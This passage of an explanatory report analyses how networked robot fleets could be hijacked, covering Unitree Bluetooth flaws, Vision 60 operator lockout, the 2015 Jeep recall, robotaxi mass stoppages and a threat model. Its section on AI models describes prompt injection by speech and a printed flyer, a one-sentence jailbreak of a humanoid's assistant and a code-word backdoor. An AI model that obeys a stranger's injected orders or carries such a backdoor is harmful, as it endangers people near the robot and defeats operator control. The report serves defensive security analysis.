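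UniPwn needed no outside help to spread, because every robot already carried the key that opened the others. UniBLEed could spread from robot to robot only while Unitree's cloud service released a new key for each victim. Every further infection therefore depended on a server that the company controlled, and Laflamme confirmed that the July repair breaks the route he used.

Nobody has credibly reported either flaw spreading in the wild. Rescana titled its report on UniBLEed *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*, but the other accounts describe only Laflamme's tests, and a security vendor's headline alone doesn't outweigh them.

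How far a robot worm could spread depends first on radio range. Mirai could spread across the whole internet, but Bluetooth usually reaches tens of metres indoors, and less through walls. A worm that used only Bluetooth would stay in one building unless someone moved a hijacked robot, for example to a trade fair or back to a rental company.

The risk also depends on how many robots are within that range. Paganini mentions warehouses, laboratories and campuses where dozens may work close together. Many Unitree robots probably have no others nearby, since a household or small laboratory usually buys one. The number of robots per site would therefore be a much better measure of the risk than total sales. Unitree may be able to estimate this from its server records, but it hasn't published any such figures.

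Unlike routers or cameras, battery-powered robots are also switched off much of the time, because they run for a session and then return to their chargers. One robot can take over another only when both are on and within range, which happens often in a factory and perhaps a few times a week in a teaching laboratory.

Finally, spread depends on the software the robots run. UniPwn affected four models with shared firmware, so a dog could in principle have infected a humanoid. UniBLEed has been confirmed on only one model. Even within one model, the share of robots still running a vulnerable version matters, and that figure isn't public either. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that spread in practice also depends on how operators configure their robots. Neither flaw can be exploited on a robot with Bluetooth switched off.

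These limits make a worldwide outbreak over Bluetooth unlikely. An infection that spreads among the robots at one site is much more plausible, and it would matter most where people work beside the robots.

A Bluetooth infection might also go unnoticed, because it sends no probes across the internet for a network telescope like the one that recorded Mirai to detect. The lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that no robots have been infected than it would be for cameras. But people usually watch a $20,000 robot while it works, and many owners are engineers who might notice odd behaviour.

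An intruder who can reach the whole fleet through the maker's servers doesn't need a worm. Qu and two colleagues from Darknavy told a 2025 conference of CCC, the German hackers' association, that a flaw in Unitree's cloud services had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. It isn't clear whether this was the missing ownership check that Laflamme found the following May. If it was, Unitree left it open for about half a year after the talk.

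### One server, many robots

| Flaw | Models | Repair on Unitree's side | Repair on each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 tunnel (March 2025) | Go1 | Key revoked, 23 March 2025 | Owner had to disable the service |
| UniPwn (September 2025) | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | None possible for a key stored on the robots | Promised 29 September 2025; still missing 7 October |
| UniBLEed (August 2026) | G1 EDU | Ownership check added, July 2026 | Firmware 1.5.5.0, 1 September 2026, not independently checked |

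Unitree's July 2026 change protected every G1 at once, including robots in storage, as SharkNinja's repair had done for its vacuums. It also let Laflamme publish before new firmware was available without giving readers a working attack. But it did not fix the errors on the robots themselves. The Hacker News notes that the route still works for someone whose account is linked to the robot or who already has its key. The change can't take back keys that the server gave out before July.

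Firmware 1.5.5.0 should fix the underlying errors. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it came out on 1 September and that Laflamme had not tested it. At the end of August, The Hacker News could find no Unitree guidance that named a safe version. Laboratories may also delay the update for months, because new firmware can break the software their researchers have written.

NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes weak protection of Unitree's firmware files, apparently on all models current in late February 2026. Makris also warned in 2025 that an intruder with full control could block a robot's firmware updates without the owner knowing. If that is right, an update would protect clean robots but not hijacked ones, and the maker's records might not distinguish between them.

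In the meantime, owners can put Unitree robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised in IEEE Spectrum. He added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which is a job for engineers. A network without internet access would also keep the robot from receiving updates.

US rules nearly stopped American owners of foreign-made robots from getting software updates. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they go on sale in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. FCC (2026) cited a finding by national security agencies that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". Rules in force since December 2025 would also have barred software changes to the robots already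 approved, but the FCC waived that ban the same day. FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows security updates until at least 1 January 2029.

Without the waiver, a measure against robot hijacking would have left existing robots permanently unrepaired. Shops may keep selling models the agency has already approved, while a safer, redesigned successor would need special approval from the Department of War. The rule also classifies robots by where they are made, which is a poor guide to whether strangers can control them.

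### The Vision 60: locking out the operator

Ghost Robotics, an American company, makes the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Spain's cybersecurity agency has published two sets of flaws in the robot.

INCIBE published the first set of flaws in October 2025, in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025). The most serious, rated 9.2, was in the link between the robot and its control tablet. The link had no encryption or login, so an outsider could imitate the tablet and take full control. The robot accepts connections over Wi-Fi and the mobile phone network, so the intruder might not have to be nearby. The researchers also found stored passwords in the controller app and unprotected sockets on the robot's body.

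The second set, from 27 July 2026, concerns version 5.5.0 of the controller app. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch the cameras, steer the robot and operate its emergency stop. An intruder with a modified app could also join a session unnoticed while the real operator was working.

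The remaining flaw is the most worrying for a robot like this. The robot did not verify who was sending its messages, so someone on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. An operator who normally stops the robot from the tablet would also lose that way of stopping it. Supervision by a trained person is the usual safeguard against a misbehaving robot, and this flaw leaves that person without control. The December 2025 takeover of the Unitree humanoid had the same effect.

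Researchers found both sets of flaws, and INCIBE marks none of the six as exploited. To use the 2026 flaws, an intruder would first have to get onto the robot's Wi-Fi, and nobody has suggested that an attack using them could spread from one Vision 60 to another. Military users may also add protections that the researchers' robot lacked.

INCIBE reported no repair in either advisory. Ghost Robotics may have sent customers a repair without INCIBE hearing of it, so some Vision 60s may be safe by now. But INCIBE reported the missing login in 2026, nine months after it had published a similar weakness in the same robot, and the second advisory does not mention any change to how the Vision 60 checks who may control it.

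## The 2015 Jeep recall and the stopping of whole car fleets

Cars are the largest group of networked machines able to kill people that have had a remote-takeover scare. In July 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the mobile phone network. The phone company closed that route within days, but repairing about 1.4 million vehicles took far longer. More recently, large numbers of driverless taxis have come to a halt in San Francisco and Wuhan. Nobody has linked either event to an intruder, but a maker that stopped a whole fleet to protect it from one could cause similar problems.

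### The open port

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive hacked into a Jeep Cherokee through its touch-screen system, Uconnect, during a test drive for *Wired*. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*, they disabled the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

Uconnect had its own connection to the Sprint mobile network. US-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a U.S. government advisory, explains that the system accepted connections from elsewhere on that network without checking who was making them. An intruder who connected this way could send commands through Uconnect to other parts of the car.

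Jeep's maker FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American company, played down the danger in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), writing that an attack required physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. Preparing the attack did require both, but Valasek and Miller attacked a car that nobody had tampered with (*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, 2015). As with the DJI and Shark vacuums, someone could study one machine and then reach others.

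FCA had known about the open port for 18 months. According to the company's own chronology (FCA US, 2015), an outside firm found it during a security test in January 2014. The radio's supplier began work immediately. New cars started to get the main improvements that July, but cars already on the road didn't get them until a year later.

### Sprint's block

FCA offered owners a software update on 16 July 2015. *Wired* published its article on 21 July. Sprint finished testing a block on the port in one market on 22 July and extended it nationwide on 23 July.

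Sprint could act this fast because every long-range attack had to cross its network. It could block them by changing its own equipment, without finding the owners or installing anything in the cars. The block didn't disrupt any services the owners used, because none depended on the open port.

The block even protected cars that FCA hadn't yet identified as vulnerable, because a network filter works on any car that connects through it, while a recall covers only the vehicles on the maker's list. In August FCA US added 7,810 Jeep Renegades to the recall and acknowledged that it had not known in mid-July that this model was affected.

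The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, warned in its notice on the Renegade recall that the carrier might not have blocked the port for all vehicles and that other ways into the cars remained. FCA said the remaining wireless route had a range of about 30 metres and affected only the roughly 3 per cent of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot.

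FCA's chronology doesn't explain why the block didn't come until July 2015. If Sprint needed only two days to set it up, it could presumably have done so in early 2014, had anyone asked. Publicity probably sped up the change, as with Yarbo.

### The recall

FCA had planned to treat the update as a free warranty repair and write to the owners. On 21 July NHTSA asked for a formal safety recall instead. The company agreed two days later, although its committee maintained that the flaw was not legally a defect. A formal recall benefits the public partly because the maker has to report how many vehicles it has repaired.

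The company began notifying owners on 25 August and posted them a USB drive with the new software. According to FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, owners could install it themselves or have a dealer do it in about half an hour. The table uses figures from FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

| Report filed | Vehicles repaired | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
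| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 75% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

Repairs had slowed to about 76,000 vehicles a quarter by the summer of 2016, and then 225,000 appeared at once. In an undated letter, FCA US told owners of certain 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokees that it had already reprogrammed their radios remotely. Remote updates may account for much of the jump, since it seems unlikely that so many owners suddenly used their USB drives.

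The final figure is very high, though slightly inflated because it includes vehicles that turned out to need no repair. FCA had advantages that the makers of the cameras infected by Mirai lacked, because cars have registered owners with postal addresses and dealers see many cars for servicing anyway. But for the first three months, most of the vehicles had only Sprint's block to protect them.

NHTSA also opened an inquiry on 24 July to check whether the repair worked, whether other flaws remained, and whether the radio's maker had supplied similar units for other vehicles (*ODI Resume*, 2015). According to the closing summary, reproduced in *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, an outside security evaluation found further flaws, which Sprint or FCA then fixed. Investigators reviewed 30 reports of suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the *Wired* article, and confirmed none.

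### Kia and Subaru

Later researchers reached cars through the makers' web services, without needing the phone network. In June 2024 Sam Curry and three colleagues found a weakness in Kia's servers that let a stranger unlock, start and locate most Kias built after 2013, knowing only the car's licence plate. They reported it on 11 June, and Kia told them on 14 August that it was fixed.

In November 2024 Curry and Shubham Shah got into a Subaru website for employees, which let them unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan and see a year of each car's movements. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours, and the researchers published their findings in January 2025. Neither flaw gave control of steering or brakes, and Curry reported no criminal use of either.

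Neither company had to recall a car, because the fault was on its servers.

### Wuhan, March 2026

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 police in Wuhan began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). AP (2026) reported that more than 100 had stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

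Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars. One passenger needed nearly two hours for a 20-minute trip and could not reach customer service by phone (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

The likely cause is a lost connection. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and switched to a "minimal risk" mode that stopped them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software. Baidu had still not published the cause when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a partial restart in Wuhan's outer districts that August.

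The stoppage also affected Baidu's competitors, because China suspended new licences for driverless vehicles (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). By July, it had resumed issuing them in only some cities.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to rise far above the usual number, and cars waited at junctions for an answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars.

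The company's filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026), says that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more from which they couldn't continue without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, so someone had to come and move it in at most 64 cases. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

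Even so, a few dozen stranded cars caused serious trouble. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services and public transport:

- A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building.
- Firefighters had to move a car at the electrical substation where the power cut had started.
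- One bus or tram lost 41 minutes behind a stopped car.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately. Tow truck operators said they had been removing Waymos for hours, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

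Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m. A company can stop taking passengers at once, but it still has to get hundreds of cars off the streets. The city counted 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many because its staff were busy with the emergency.

### What a safer halt requires

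Switching off a whole hijacked fleet, though an obvious response, could add to the disruption. In San Francisco, most of Waymo's cars were still working and could drive away. If Waymo had ordered all 829 to stop where they were and wait for a person, the city could have had up to thirteen times as many cars to retrieve, in the dark, with the emergency services already overloaded.

Cars therefore need to be able to leave the traffic lane without a server's help before they stop. The cars in Wuhan apparently could not or did not do this. A mandatory Chinese standard, which its drafters completed in June 2026, would require driverless cars to use onboard systems to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance safely.

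A company may also have to free stalled cars in a particular order. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Waiting cars also use up their batteries, and a car with a flat battery can't respond to a command to move, whoever sends it. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes Waymos that ran out of power in holiday traffic that July and blocked the road for hours.

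Someone also has to collect the cars that can't move. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and test those plans with the city. Waymo told the regulator that the December event raised no safety issue that needed new rules. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. But at a hearing described in SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, Waymo agreed with officials that companies rely too much on firefighters and police to move disabled cars.

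Halting a fleet works best with some warning. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after flooded streets had trapped several cars and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, with another storm forecast, the company paused rides across the Bay Area in advance (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). A maker that learns of a flaw from a researcher before any criminal has used it has similar warning, so it can stop accepting new trips, let the current ones finish and repair the cars in the depot.

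If an intruder already controls the cars, stopping them immediately may be safer than letting them finish their trips, even if they block a road. The maker also can't rely on an order sent through servers that the intruder controls. The phone company could cut the connection, but Sprint's action in 2015 would be a poor guide because it closed one unused port on cars with human drivers. Cutting off driverless cars completely could repeat what happened in Wuhan, unless they can park themselves without a connection.

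### Remote access to Chinese-made buses

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority in Oslo, tested two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. It ran the tests inside a mountain, where it could control the signals that reached the buses. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus, including the battery and power systems, over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics. In theory, the maker could use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

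The findings, published that autumn, set off a debate in Denmark, where the operator Movia had 262 Yutong buses. Some politicians and officials worried that China could halt public transport in a crisis. Yutong said it followed local laws and used the data only for maintenance and improvements. Movia's Jeppe Gaard argued that any vehicle with online software, not just Chinese buses, could in principle be switched off remotely.

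Gaard is right about the technology, and as with Yarbo and Unitree, outsiders may discover the maker's access. But a government may still reasonably worry more about a maker that a rival state could pressure. Ruter's test found that Yutong had this access but did not find that the company had ever misused it.

Ruter planned stricter requirements for future purchases and a way to hold back updates and inspect them before they reached a bus. It did not propose scrapping the buses. It also noted that the Yutong bus connected to the internet through a single SIM card, which staff could remove. Removing the card cuts off the maker's remote access, but someone must then install each security fix by hand, as with the VDL bus and most of the Jeeps in the 2015 recall.

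## A threat model for hijacked robot fleets

A threat model is a structured statement of who might attack a class of machines, by what route, with what effect, and what defenses exist. Ruter asked similar questions about its own buses when it tested them inside a mountain to learn who could reach them from outside and what that person could do. For robots, most of the evidence has to come from researchers' demonstrations, because criminals have done so little with them.

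### No criminal robot botnet on record

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a criminal botnet made of robots. The closest case is the hijacking of at least three Ecovacs vacuums in May 2024. Strangers drove other people's robots, but seem to have got in one household at a time, and nothing suggests that they built a lasting network. Unitree said in 2025 that hackers had changed data on customers' machines, which could be a second case, but the company may have meant the researchers.

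The most likely explanation is that criminals have much easier targets, such as the unprotected TV boxes that Kimwolf took over. Botnet operators mostly make money from internet connections, and a robot's motors add nothing to a traffic flood or a proxy service.

A small or quiet robot botnet could exist without anyone having recognised it. Researchers who studied Mirai couldn't identify most of the infected devices, so a robot among them might have passed as an unknown Linux machine. An intrusion through a maker's servers might show only in that maker's logs. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has misused thousands of robots in a way their owners would notice, but weak evidence that nobody has hijacked robots quietly.

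### The ways in

Default passwords were a problem on robots years before the recent cases. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270*, an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, covers MiR's mobile robots, which carry loads around factories and warehouses. Their wireless login had a well-known default password that also appeared in MiR's old user guides. Researchers confirmed the flaw on two models, and MiR said three more might have it.

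A related entry, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276*, concerns the safety controller, a separate computer that halts the robot when something comes too close. The controller also had a default password, which an intruder could use to disable that stop. The robot would still navigate normally, so its operators might not notice until it failed to stop for someone.

The table sets these robots beside the cases from earlier sections.

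| Route | Cases | How much of a fleet it reaches | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory password | Mirai, MiR robots, Yarbo | Every unit with that password that an intruder can connect to | Criminal use on cameras and routers; only demonstrated on robots |
| Owner's reused password | Ecovacs | One household per password | Misused in May 2024, if the likely explanation is right |
| Maker's servers | DJI Romo, Shark, Pudu | Potentially every machine online, in some cases one region at a time | Demonstrated |
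| Updates and remote support | Yarbo, Unitree Go1 | Every machine with the support channel, whatever its owner's settings | Demonstrated |
| Infection before sale | BadBox 2.0, XCPE | Up to every unit of an affected model | Criminal use on TV boxes; no robot case |
| Another device on the home network | Kimwolf | Machines that accept local commands without checking the sender | Criminal use on TV boxes; no robot case |
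| Short-range wireless | UniPwn, UniBLEed | Robots within Bluetooth range, and possibly their neighbours in turn | Demonstrated |
| AI model | Unitree Go2 at Black Hat | Robots that can hear or see the attacker's message | Demonstrated |

Criminals have used some of these routes on a very large scale, but only against stationary devices. The route through the maker's servers reaches the most robots for the least work, but it has only been demonstrated. It is also the easiest to close, since SharkNinja did so with one change to its own settings. An intruder who used it to move robots would probably lose access soon afterwards, so it is a poor basis for a long-lasting botnet.

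Infection before sale would last longer, as the XCPE boxes show. Nobody has reported it in a robot, but robot makers also build on other people's software, and the infection could come through any of those suppliers. *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on robots run by large AI models and cites a study of a tampered version of SROS 2, a set of security tools for the Robot Operating System. A robot maker that installed such a copy could ship infected robots without knowing it.

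An attacker may also have several ways into the same robot, as with Yarbo's mower, so fixing one may not be enough. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) warns that weaknesses like those in Unitree's G1 will "scale massively" once companies depend on humanoids for critical work. It advises buyers to plan how they would keep working if they had to take a whole fleet offline.

### What the flaw database counts

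The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, built the public robot-flaw database of December 2026. The database covers publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, with data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the main results of the group's first analysis.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All types: open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
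| All types: attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robots: open over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots: confirmed repair | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots: possible serious effect on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 65.5 per cent figure counts flaws, not robots that anyone on the internet can reach, and "over a network" can include a network that outsiders can't normally reach. For example, the flaw in the MiR safety controller counts as a network flaw in the GCVE catalogue, although a warehouse robot would normally sit behind its owner's firewall. Kimwolf showed that a firewall can fail, but it does keep out the kind of random scanning that built Mirai.

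The repair figure probably misses some unannounced repairs, but it can also make manufacturers look better than they should, because a confirmed repair means only that a fix exists, and owners may not have installed it.

The records are also far from a random sample of robot flaws. Researchers study machines that they can afford to buy and open up, so Unitree's cheap robots probably get more attention than a welding arm in a car factory. One person can add several records for a single model, and robots that nobody has examined don't appear at all. Each flaw counts once regardless of how many robots have it, so a password shared by more than 11,000 mowers counts the same as a bug in a laboratory prototype. Remote flaws also bring researchers more attention than flaws that require physical access, which may inflate the share of remote flaws in the records.

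There is also a commercial interest. On CTFtime, a listings site for hacking contests, the group describes its Robotic Hacking Village as the work of researchers from VicOne's robot laboratory. VicOne sells security for cars and robots, and it helped build the database. The underlying records are public, so anyone can check them, but the group acknowledges that it used its own judgement to classify 81 flaws as having possible safety effects.

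These biases are a limited problem for the threat model because an attacker needs only one suitable flaw in one popular model to hijack a fleet. The Shark and Yarbo cases show that such flaws exist, but how common they are across all robots is unknown.

### The AI model as a way in

A robot that takes orders in plain language, or plans its actions from camera images, may also follow a stranger's words. In August 2026 a team called BT6 demonstrated this at Black Hat, a security conference, by using speech and images to make a Unitree Go2 behave aggressively. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the team did not break into the controller, steal a login or change the firmware. The speech and images reached two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's AI model for robots, through the robot's ordinary microphone and camera, and the model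 treated them as instructions.

BT6 described three kinds of failure that a stranger's message can cause. The robot can move in ways that conflict with its task or safety rules, take orders from someone other than the operator, or ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later commands. In the third case, an owner who normally stops the robot by speaking to it would lose that control and would need a stop button that works without the AI model.

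Other teams have got similar results. Two months earlier, VicOne's researchers held up a printed flyer that made a robot dog throw a punch instead of making a friendly gesture, as described in iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne had trained the dog's model itself for the show, so this is evidence about the method and not about any product on sale. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) also reports that misleading text in the surroundings can take over an autonomous machine's decisions.

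Robots that run the same AI model share its weaknesses, much as cameras of one type shared a factory password. A message that fools one robot will probably fool many others, though less reliably than a shared password works, because the result can vary with the light, the noise and the robot's current task. The attacker also has to get the message to each robot. A spoken message or a sign affects only robots in the same room or street, while a flaw in the maker's servers could let an attacker reach robots in every country where they are sold.

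Tampering with the model itself would remove that limit. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an experiment in which computer scientists planted a backdoor in an AI model that a single secret code word could trigger. If a maker installed a model like that across its fleet, every robot would carry the backdoor, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. Gong and colleagues point out that an intruder in a cloud service could also feed false information to an intact model. The change to the talking robot Eiliko's stored memory was a small example of this.

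Speech can also be the first step in an ordinary hijacking. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a 2025 talk by Darknavy researchers to the German hackers' association, describes how they used a single sentence to get past the restrictions on a Unitree humanoid's AI assistant, then gained full control of the robot's computer. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports a staged test in which a hijacked humanoid used short-range wireless to take over a second robot, which was not connected to the network, within minutes. On command, one robot walked up to a mannequin and hit it. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* places such demonstrations at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai. Like the later test with two G1s, the staged test does not show how far an infection would spread.

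Newer models are harder to manipulate. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released an open test of how well robots resist such manipulation, and reported 99.5 per cent resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). If that means one attempt in 200 succeeds, it is a great improvement on models that follow instructions on a flyer. But an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed, and the same attempt may then work on other robots with the same model.

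Refusing harmful orders also solves only part of the problem. "Stop here" is harmless when it comes from the owner, but a robot that obeys it from any passer-by may block a doorway or a tram line. The robot has to check whether the speaker is authorised as well as whether the order is harmful. The Shark and DJI servers similarly failed to distinguish between a valid message and an authorised sender.

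BT6 also found more conventional weaknesses in the Go2. These included ways to forge messages during wireless updates, several flaws that let an attacker control the robot over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and ways around earlier fixes. BT6 reported that an attacker might alter the part of the storage used for a factory reset, so a reset might not remove the malware. The firmware also contained a built-in skill whose name refers to attacking people. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by leaving such functions out.

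### Who would want a robot fleet

Proxy operators and data thieves want the owner to notice nothing. A robot vacuum would serve a proxy operator about as well as a TV box does, and the operator would have good reason not to interfere with its movement. In 2024, at least two of the three Ecovacs owners known to have had their robots hijacked switched them off or unplugged them, and a proxy service would then have lost its connection through those homes. Visible misuse would also attract journalists, police and the maker, and the maker might then fix the whole fleet. The robots in a botnet built for money would therefore probably keep cleaning floors as usual.

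Owners could easily miss such a botnet. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found that a humanoid was sending sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without its operator noticing. No criminal is known to have been involved, but a thief's traffic could look much the same. Robots also collect data that routers don't, such as floor plans and private conversations, which may be worth more to a fraudster than the robot's internet connection.

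Extortionists need the victim to notice the attack and lose money from it. Their likely targets are companies that can't work without their robots, or a maker worried about its reputation. Halting machines would be enough to put pressure on either. There is no public case of anyone holding a robot fleet to ransom. One reason may be that the maker can often take back control quickly, as Subaru did within a day, which would leave an extortionist little to bargain with. The threat would last much longer if the intruder had damaged software on the robots themselves, as VPNFilter's operators may have been able to do with routers.

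State hackers have shown the most patience, and a state could use a robot fleet to prepare for a conflict, much as American officials believe Volt Typhoon was preparing for one. It might first use the robots to collect pictures and sound, and only later halt them. A state that can put pressure on the maker may not need to hack anything, which is the worry about Yutong's buses. So far the concern rests on access and motive, and no published case shows a state misusing robots.

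Pranksters have the weakest motive but are the most likely culprits in the only known case of misuse. They earn nothing from hijacking robots, so they have little reason to persist once a company locks them out. They also have no income that depends on going unnoticed, and may not think about what happens if a robot hits someone.

AI tools are making this group larger. IOActive (2026), a security company that had studied robot flaws nine years earlier, argues that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge. In the tests it describes, an AI security agent received only each robot's name and access to it. IOActive has an interest in this claim because it contributed to the tests and sells security testing, but Azdoufal's accidental discovery of 7,000 vacuums using an AI coding assistant also supports it.

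The motives above cover only deliberate harm. Botnet operators can also break devices by accident, as they did in the Deutsche Telekom outage. A proxy program on a robot might compete for computing power with the steering software, so the robot could malfunction even if the operator wants it to behave normally.

### How robots differ from cameras

Unlike the devices in most IoT botnets, a robot can hit someone. How badly it could hurt them depends on its weight, speed and tools, so a single threat level for all robots would be misleading. A hijacked vacuum may frighten a dog or film a bedroom, whereas Yarbo's mower or a falling Unitree G1 could seriously injure someone.

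Robot fleets also tend to be smaller than botnets. Yarbo's and Eiliko's number in the tens of thousands, although Shark's exceeds a million. There are therefore already enough home vacuums to support a very large botnet, but still comparatively few robots that could do serious physical harm.

With few robot makers, one company's mistake can expose several models, but one change on its servers can also protect them. No single company could have repaired all the devices in the Mirai botnet. The danger is greatest if the intruder gets into the maker's own systems, because the company that has to make the repair is then itself compromised.

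A robot vacuum on its dock can stay connected day and night, but walking robots have limited battery life and are often switched off. A lasting botnet of walking robots would therefore need malware that survives restarts, which Mirai does not.

People are also more likely to notice that a machine has been hijacked if it moves. A hijacked camera looks like any other, but owners will unplug a vacuum that starts moving by itself and shouts. They can notice only unusual behavior, though, and can't see traffic that a vacuum relays while it is charging.

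Security also varies widely between makers. Surve and colleagues scored the security of three humanoids, SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and a robot called Digit, and the scores ranged from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent. The review also found that only a few studies followed an attack from one part of a robot to another, although the worst cases worked this way. In Yarbo's case, a login weakness led to control of the treads. Surve and colleagues therefore recommend limits in the lowest layer of control, which would cap what the motors can do regardless of the commands sent by higher layers.

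### Do more devices mean more physical harm?

More bots make a DDoS attack stronger because their traffic adds up at the target. Physical harm may not grow with fleet size in the same way. Research on the power grid is a useful test, because the effects of many small devices add up there too.

In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated a botnet of high-wattage appliances, such as air conditioners and heaters. They concluded that an attacker who switched enough of them on or off at once could cause local power cuts and, in the worst case, large blackouts. In a 2019 reply, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick added the grid's automatic protections to the simulation and found that a large blackout would be much harder to cause than the first study suggested. The protections might cut off some customers or split the grid into parts, but most of the system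 would keep running.

Both studies are simulations, and no real botnet attack has tested their results. The reply is more realistic because real grids do have these protections, which engineers built to handle sudden failures of power stations and lines. Such an attack could still leave some customers without power. The number of hijacked devices alone was a poor guide to the damage, because so much depended on how the grid responded.

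Robot vacuums and mowers would be a weak tool for this kind of attack, since they use far less power than heaters. Most of the harm they could do is local. A hijacked mower endangers the people beside it, and a second one in another town doesn't make the first more dangerous. A larger fleet can still do more harm in total, but only through the robots that are running near people.

Harm can add up where robots share a resource with little spare capacity, most clearly on roads. A few dozen stranded Waymo cars delayed emergency services in San Francisco, while the same number spread across a country would have been a minor nuisance. To estimate the risk, a fleet owner should therefore count the robots on one street or in one hospital corridor before looking at worldwide sales.

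The grid's protections worked in the simulation because they act automatically and don't depend on the hijacked appliances. A robot's equivalent would be a stop button that cuts the motor circuit, or a speed limit that its main computer can't change. Yarbo's emergency stop, if Makris is right about it, and the safety controller on MiR's robots both fell short of that.

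## Who can act against a hijacked fleet, and how fast

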